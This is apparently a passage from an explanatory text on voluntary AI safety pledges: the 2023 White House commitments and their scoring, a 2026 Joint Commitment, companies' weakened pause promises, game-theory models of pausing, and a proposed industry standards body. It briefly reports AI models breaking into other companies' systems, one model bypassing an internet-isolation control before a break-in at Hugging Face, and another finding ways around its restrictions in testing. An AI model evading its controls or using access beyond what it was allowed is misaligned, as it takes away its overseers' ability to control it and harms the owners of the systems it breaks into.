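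When business leaders named the main obstacles to responsible AI, 59% chose gaps in knowledge and training, 48% chose budgets and 41% chose uncertainty about regulation. Only 14% chose a lack of executive support, though executives may not be reliable judges of their own support. Training may not be the remedy. A 2018 field study of an ethics course at a Dutch bank found no effect on the advice that staff then gave.

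### The ethics-washing argument

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing are making roughly this argument:

1. Ethical principles are so vague that a company can claim to follow them whatever it does.
2. Adopting them costs almost nothing, so careless companies adopt them as readily as careful ones.
3. Legislators are slower to regulate an industry that appears to be regulating itself.
4. So voluntary principles leave the public worse off than having none.

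Principles that are vague and easy to adopt would be useless, but they would do harm only if they also delayed or weakened laws, or led people to trust companies that don't deserve it.

One criticism of ethics principles is that they are vague. The differences that Jobin and colleagues found support this criticism, and *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes a similar one in its title. The usual reply is that a principle is only a starting point and that people make it precise by applying it. This happened in the instructions for coding agents, where accountability mostly became a rule that a human must approve certain actions, and transparency became a rule that the agent must report its work honestly. But developers also narrowed the principles as they applied them. Almost all the transparency rules concerned reporting to developers and maintainers, and the files rarely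 mentioned society or the environment. A company that makes its own principles precise can choose whichever meaning suits it.

Publishing principles costs little, but carrying them out can be expensive. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, about two in five of the very largest companies planned to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, though some of that would go on legal services. Employees and critics can also quote a public code against the company later. McNamara and colleagues say that one benefit of a code is that it gives employees a reason to refuse unethical work. Their experiment did not test this, because it asked isolated individuals what they would do and gave them nobody to argue with. The Dutch study came closer to testing it, and found that a customer who brought up the oath got better advice. This suggests that a code can have an effect when the people it is meant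 to protect know about it and use it.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* quotes the philosopher Michael Davis, who argued in 1998 that a code of ethics is central to judging engineers' conduct and to understanding engineering as a profession. This is a fair defence, but it applies better to professions that can discipline their members. Software developers generally don't need a licence, so the ACM cannot stop anyone from writing software.

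The claim that ethics principles delay legislation is the hardest part of the argument to test, because nobody can observe when legislators would have acted if companies had published no principles. The principles could plausibly cause delay by making the public more trusting. Many of the documents that companies issued stressed building public trust in AI, and a few others warned that such trust could reduce scrutiny. But the principles did not prevent legislation. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that called for human oversight of AI, and the EU AI Act later made such oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Norms can prepare the way for law, but this can take a long time. American toy makers had a voluntary safety standard for more than thirty years before a compulsory one replaced it.

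Companies seem to pay more attention to laws than to principles when both exist. In the 2025 survey, 60% of organisations said the EU's data protection law influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the AI Act. Only 16% named the OECD's AI principles, down from 21% the year before. A legislator who accepts principles instead of a law is therefore probably choosing the weaker influence on companies.

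## Turning a public pledge into a checklist and scoring it

Governments that relied on voluntary pledges instead of laws for AI have sometimes asked companies for more than principles. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test, secure and report on their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

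The White House published only three pages of text. It did not define what would count as keeping each commitment, and nobody had the job of monitoring the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

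### From a promise to a score

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities and societal risks (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
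| Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Each indicator is an extract from the White House text, so companies were scored only on promises they had made. One commitment covers model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The text required companies to keep weights in a secure environment, to have a programme for detecting insider threats, and to limit access to people who need it for their jobs, and each requirement became an indicator.

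Anthropic passed the first because it had published the security practices it was introducing to protect its weights, including controls that require two people to act together. It passed the second because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It failed the third because the policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic scored two out of three, or 67%, on this commitment.

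Wang and colleagues calculated each company's overall score by dividing its number of passes by 30. OpenAI passed 25, which gives 83.3%. It had not published enough about an insider threat programme, its model's limitations, the uses its model was suitable for, the powers of its trust and safety team, or its efforts to help citizens understand AI.

Every indicator counts equally, so the seven on public reporting make up almost a quarter of the total, while the two on rewarding outsiders make up 7%. The White House did not assign these weights. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, OpenAI would score 85% and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

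Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. They call this substantial agreement, but with only two possible answers, two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without specifying what powers that meant. The researchers decided that a company should at least identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks, a standard that only Google and Inflection met.

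Some companies judged themselves more favourably. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security holes, as rewarding outsiders who find flaws. It got no points for this because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

### Who scored well

The average score was 53.3% in the paper's full results (52% in the published abstract). Anthropic came second with 80%, followed by Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

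Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. The 17% average is uncertain because the paper's text counts Palantir among those 11, while its grid of individual scores gives Palantir full marks. Using the grid's score would raise the average to 23%, since a single entry can move a result by six percentage points with only 16 companies.

The 92% for helping people recognise AI-generated content is misleadingly high. Anthropic passed all four indicators by default because it made no models that produce audio or images. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment.

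Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum has published guidance that may help its members keep their promises, but some of the gap comes from the scoring. Amazon and Anthropic each earned two points for sharing information just because they belonged to the Forum. Two points are worth 6.7 percentage points, so these points explain at most a fifth of the gap.

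Early signatories also did better, with the seven from July 2023 averaging 69% and the eight from September averaging 44.6%. But the July group consisted of all six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%. One company is not enough to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of joining the Forum, or either from the effect of being a large developer with staff to write things down. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

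### What a score of 83% measures

The researchers found adequate public evidence for 25 of the 30 things OpenAI had promised, giving it a score of 83%. For three reasons, this score does not mean that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises.

Companies get no credit for work they don't disclose, so one that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so companies could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Silence is easiest to excuse on security, since a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

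**A company can also disclose a practice and carry it out badly.** OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, finishing them in a week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, partly so that each company would control its own score. They also gave credit for helpful steps even if the company's other actions undermined them. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

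**The scores have no baseline.** The researchers' automated search covered everything from the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it had done before it signed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to advertise them. To estimate the effect of signing, researchers would need to score the same companies on what they had published by June 2023, and score developers that never signed, such as Mistral, for both dates. The difference-in-differences method could then separate the pledge's effect on disclosure from a general trend towards disclosure, but it would not measure the effect on safety.

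The scores are still useful for comparing companies' public accountability, and another investigation supports part of the pattern. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

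### Three tests for a pledge

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, stating a goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Commitments should also fit the companies that sign them, because asking a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights makes little sense. Finally, the public should be able to verify them. For instance, every signatory could be required to publish a report six months later on what it did about each commitment.

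The 2023 text made it easier to check companies' compliance where its wording was precise. It explicitly listed models' ability to copy themselves among the risks to test for, so Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted by Transformer, could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for related abilities. The promise to reward people who find flaws was looser. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought that even a programme with such large gaps "arguably complies with the commitment".

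The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse suited the signatories better. Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms. The best example the researchers found for public verification was a web page where Anthropic lists every commitment it has made and what it has done about each. The page contains only Anthropic's account, but critics can use it to dispute specific claims.

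### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after several AI models had broken into other companies' systems, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to:

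1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
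4. give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and receiving reports from the internal team and the auditors.

*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the agreement is one page long and sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding".

The original text also had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column below applies the third test.

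| Deadline | Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team; an old team with a new name might count |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, but any roadmap would do |
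| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | Hardly; a company that holds no meeting can still say it aimed to |

The Joint Commitment fits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments did, because there are fewer of them and it covers how they train and deploy frontier models. It also provides for an outside auditor, whereas the 2023 commitments mentioned outside experts only for red-teaming. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four points requires the company to publish the findings. As Stan points out, the commitment also sets no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and then hear nothing from it for a year.

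The Joint Commitment is weakest on precision. Both the internal team and the auditor must assess whether controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so modest controls that work as designed would pass. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Joint Commitment also repeats the word "empower" from the 2023 commitments, a word for which Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criterion.

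Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices before they signed. Anyone who scores the companies in February 2027 should therefore list what each had in place on 28 September 2026 and give separate credit for anything new. They should also not treat a control's existence as proof of safety. Deutscher reports that OpenAI already had a mechanism to isolate a model from the internet, but the model bypassed it before the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

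### Rewriting a vague promise

Suppose the six companies wanted to make their second promise, to "empower an internal team", into something an outsider could check. They might replace it with this invented version:

> By 31 January 2027 we will publish the names of the person who leads our model safety team and the board committee that person reports to. Before we release a frontier model, or let one use the internet during testing, the team will check our controls against our published list of failures. If a control fails, the team can stop the release or the test. Only the chief executive can overrule the team, and must send written reasons to the board committee within seven days. Every six months we will publish how many models the team checked, how many times it stopped a release or a test, and how many times the chief executive overruled it.

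An evaluator could turn this into yes-or-no indicators without having to decide what "empower" means. They would check whether the company has named the team's leader, published the list of failures and released the six-monthly figures on time. An outsider could check all of this online. Only someone with access to the company's records could check whether the figures are true, but an auditor would now have a definite claim to verify.

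The new wording also has gaps. "Frontier model" needs a definition, or a company could avoid the checks by describing a model as a minor update. The 2023 commitments had the same problem. In July they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have argued that they did not apply to any product it was selling. By September the text referred to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

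Six-monthly figures that show no stoppages could mean that the controls worked every time or that the team was afraid to object. A company that knows outsiders count its stoppages might stage a few harmless ones. The list of failures could also be out of date within months, so the company would have to revise it and publish each version.

Precise pledges are also harder to get companies to sign. The leaders of six companies may sign a page of general promises at a White House lunch but refuse one that limits their power to launch a product. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the details in appendices or supporting documents, which would keep the main text readable but would not make the details easier to agree to. The December deadlines suggest a more practical route, in which companies sign something vague and a task force negotiates the specifics later. So far, those specifics mainly cover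 who does the work and when, not how well they must do it.

### A first step or a substitute for law

Supporters of the Joint Commitment mostly defend it as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Several people made a similar case for the 2023 commitments, telling Transformer that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

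Trump offered a different defence, that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. This is an odd way to defend a document that requires outside auditors. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also already test models and find flaws that developers then fix.

Critics object mainly to the lack of penalties. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Some had taken a similar view of the 2023 commitments. Grant Fergusson of the digital rights group EPIC said that companies had assembled "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought voluntary testing would not be enough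 forever and that external assessments would eventually need "teeth".

Hardly anyone claims that the Joint Commitment is enforceable, so the two sides disagree mainly about what will follow. If it leads to a law, or at least to audits that Congress could later make compulsory, its vagueness may be worth accepting. Free Press Journal reports that it leaves room for later legislation, and The News International notes that state and federal bills had already included internal controls and outside auditors. But Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, with Congress at an impasse.

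The evidence from other industries supports the critics. Firms clean up voluntarily roughly as far as the threat of a law pushes them, and a president who opposes the law weakens that threat. States and courts could supply some of the missing pressure. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm that the Joint Commitment is supposed to prevent.

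### Other pledges

**The G7's Hiroshima code** does more for public verification than either White House pledge. The 2023 code contains 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI, on matters such as risk management, security and transparency. Companies signed the White House commitments but not this code. In 2025 the OECD added a reporting framework, under which it publishes companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. This reduces the problem of silence, because readers learn more when a company skips a direct question that its competitors answer, such as one about its insider threat programme, than when its website doesn't mention the subject. But taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

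The AI elections accord, which 20 technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024, was much narrower. It covered AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates or election officials, or that mislead voters about how to vote. It also applied to a particular year's elections, so evaluators knew when to look. These terms were clearly defined, but the promises were weak. Companies undertook to "seek" to detect such fakes on their platforms, a promise that is almost impossible to break. To judge whether the accord worked, an evaluator would need to know how many fakes each platform found, how quickly it acted and roughly how many it missed, but the accord did not require companies to publish this information.

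Companies went back to broad principles with the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The ten principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted them and describes their aim as "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. To score a company on that aim, an evaluator would first have to decide what a company that was not human-centred would do differently.

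## Keeping a costly safety promise when competitors do not

An AI company can appoint a safety team or publish a report without losing customers. Holding back its best model costs much more, especially if a rival releases a similar one. Several companies promised in their safety frameworks to hold back a model if it proved too dangerous. These frameworks are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and state what it will do if it finds them.

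### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to each publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to explain what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

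The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that five of the nine leading developers it examined had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not, although Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft also have frameworks, but the institute did not assess them.

A framework is a series of if-then rules. For instance, a developer might decide that a model needs extra safeguards if it could help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus. The developer tests each new model for that ability and sets the threshold for action some way below the point of real danger, because testers can miss what a model can do. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add the safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens and better protection against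 theft of the model, and has to wait if they aren't ready.

These rules have worked in an easy case. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. The safeguards were ready, so the company released the model the same day and lost no time to its competitors.

The institute's reviewers found several ways the rules could fail. Few thresholds were quantitative, so outsiders could not tell what test result would require a company to act. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

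### How four companies changed their promises to pause

| Company | Promise in its first framework | What the reviewers found by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Pause training of more powerful models if safety measures fell behind | Would consider a pause, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI (2023) | Stop developing any model whose risk remained "critical" despite safeguards | Might adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
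| Google DeepMind (2024) | Put development or release on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards were not ready | Had in effect voided the promise |
| Meta (2025) | Stop developing a model if it posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce | Had backslid on the promise |

Anthropic's change attracted the most criticism, partly because its promise had been the best known. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, Anthropic gave up a firm promise about its conduct but promised more disclosure through risk reports and external reviews. The policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. By July the company had revised the policy four more times. It publishes a marked-up copy with each version, so the changes are easy to find.

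Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could backfire. In an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company warned against a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast".

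In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind argued that one company's security measures do much less good if the rest of the field does not adopt them. According to the reviewers, Meta's later framework narrowed the risks it covered, did not disclose its thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment.

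The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it also suits the companies, and each company decides for itself when the exception applies. A conditional promise would be easier to trust if the company stated in advance what a competitor would have to do to trigger the exception, what evidence would show it, and which safeguards would stay in place regardless. Without those details, a company could point to almost any careless rival as a reason to go ahead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

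Companies still hold models back. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused deployment of an unreleased model after the model found ways around its restrictions during internal tests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to work on protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

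So a company may sometimes pause alone without losing much. But six weeks is a short delay, and pausing a model's general release, as Anthropic did, is a smaller sacrifice than pausing training. Anthropic was also facing mounting criticism from people who work on AI safety when it announced the pause, so it had a reason to repair its reputation. Neither case shows that a company would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it. Anthropic may soon make a broader promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the company's plan for a policy on how fast development itself should go, alongside the rules for individual models.

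### What the AI Safety Index can show

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the area grades.

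| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Expert graders can consider things that a yes-or-no checklist would miss. A company might earn a point on a checklist for having a safety advisory group, but an expert can mark the company down because executives may overrule the group. Experts can also use press reports and lawsuits.

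Outsiders can't reproduce the grades, because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute also keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers don't know how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is probably too large to be explained by the choice of reviewers, but the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is meaningless. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because this edition added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, but that alone doesn't show how much its conduct changed.

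Like the White House scorecard, the index mostly measures what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it had to assume their official reports were truthful.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk. In 2023 it called on all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

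These leanings matter most for the grades on existential safety, where no company got more than a D+ and the reviewers had to judge whether companies' plans for controlling future systems were adequate. They matter less for the finding that four companies weakened their promises to pause, which a reader who thinks the institute is alarmist can check by comparing the old and new frameworks. One reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board" is harder to establish, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added exceptions for competitors' behaviour in 2025.

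### Why a lone promise fails

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to pause. In this invented example, a higher score means a better outcome for the company. If both pause, each scores 3, because they have time to make their models safer and neither falls behind. If both continue, each scores 1. If only one pauses, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4.

| | B pauses | B continues |
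|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

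A promise by A alone gives B no reason to pause. If B believes A will pause whatever happens, B can get 4 by continuing, which leaves A with 0. If B doesn't believe it, B continues anyway. A could instead promise to pause only while an inspector confirms that B has paused too. B would then get 3 for pausing and close to 1 for continuing, because A would soon resume if B continued. This works only if the inspector catches B before B has built up a lead.

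A penalty makes pausing attractive even if neither company trusts the other. Suppose inspectors can see who continues, and whoever does so loses 2.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A continues** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Now A should pause no matter what it expects B to do, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. The same is true for B, so both pause.

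The penalty of 2 points deters companies because it is larger than the 1 point a company gains by continuing. If inspectors caught only some violations, the expected penalty would be 2 times the chance of getting caught, so they would have to catch more than half. If overtaking a rival were worth 6 points instead of 4, a company would gain 3 points by continuing, and the penalty would not deter it even if inspectors caught every violation. The value of a lead in AI could easily rise this way as models become more capable.

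The example assumes that continuing is mainly a commercial decision, but a company may also fear disaster. Suppose that a disaster happens if at least one company continues, and that it lowers each company's payoff by 10. If both pause, each still gets 3, but a company that continues alone now gets −6, so a company should pause if it is confident that the other will. If it expects the other to continue, it should continue too, because it would get −9 instead of the −10 it would get by pausing. Such companies need reliable verification more than penalties. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do so makes sense for a company in this position, but a company that never expects to have to pause could make the same offer without giving anything up.

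Verification is difficult because a training run inside a private data centre is much harder for an inspector to observe than the release of a model. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would need agreed rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. No such agreement exists, and the Joint Commitment of September 2026 does not mention a pause.

### A FINRA for AI

An industry body could both carry out inspections and impose penalties. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmarks for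 which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a release from the first day. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but told Kahn's newsletter that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

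FINRA's power comes from the law. A firm that sells securities to the American public generally has to be a member, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to it. In the pause example, a body like FINRA could impose the penalty of 2 on both companies, whether or not they agreed to it.

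OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies have not said how it would enforce them. Unless it gets real enforcement powers, it will be less like FINRA than like the early Responsible Care programme, which never expelled a member.

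FINRA has legal powers, but it has not always enforced its rules strictly. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the example, this would be a penalty smaller than the gain from continuing. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA put no firms on its list of high-risk brokers in the first year it could, though SLCG thought at least 13 belonged there. SLCG is paid to advise on securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers.

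An AI body could be easier for its industry to capture than FINRA. FINRA supervises thousands of brokerages, whereas a handful of AI developers would fund the AI body and employ many of the people qualified to work for it. Hassabis also expects these developers to help write the first tests. Independent board members and secret test questions would reduce this risk, as would funding from a compulsory levy that companies could not withhold after a bad result.

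### Antitrust law and the companies outside

American antitrust law allows companies to share safety standards more readily than to agree on a pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its justification. Felstead argues that courts might treat a joint pause the same way. A company that pauses alone is legally safe because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk, and separate contracts between each company and the same auditor carry less. But the terms that would make a pause work, which are verification, duties to notify competitors and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

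Companies could argue that their agreement protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a professional society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would endanger public safety. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that courts may be more lenient with professional rules that correct a market failure, such as customers' lack of information, and don't directly affect price or output. That leniency might extend to common tests for dangerous capabilities, but probably not to a coordinated slowdown.

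Uncertainty about the law can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win in court. An earlier article in Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, possibly because they feared regulators. Companies can ask the government for an opinion in advance, but Just Security reports that this often takes months. Felstead suggests that regulators publish guidance on safety cooperation. A law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds would solve the problem more completely, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he sees no sign that one will pass soon.

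A standards body also has little effect on companies that don't join. In the example with penalties, suppose B stays outside the scheme and continues. A can get 1 by staying outside and continuing too, but if it joins, the best it can do is pause and get 0. So A has no reason to join unless B does. The founders of a voluntary body could agree that its strictest rules take effect only once every leading developer has signed.

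Getting every competitor to follow the same rules may be difficult. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the body. Meta still signed the Joint Commitment two weeks later. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal would cover any frontier model deployed in the United States, including Chinese and open ones, so a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to pass the tests. But once a company anywhere has published a model's weights, people can copy and run them without its permission. Kahn adds that the rules would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military, since it would not need to sell the model to anyone.

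## Choosing, paying and checking an auditor

The six companies that signed the Joint Commitment have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. Unless the terms change, each will choose and pay its own. This auditee-pays model is standard in financial accounting and many other kinds of auditing, but an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

### When honesty pays

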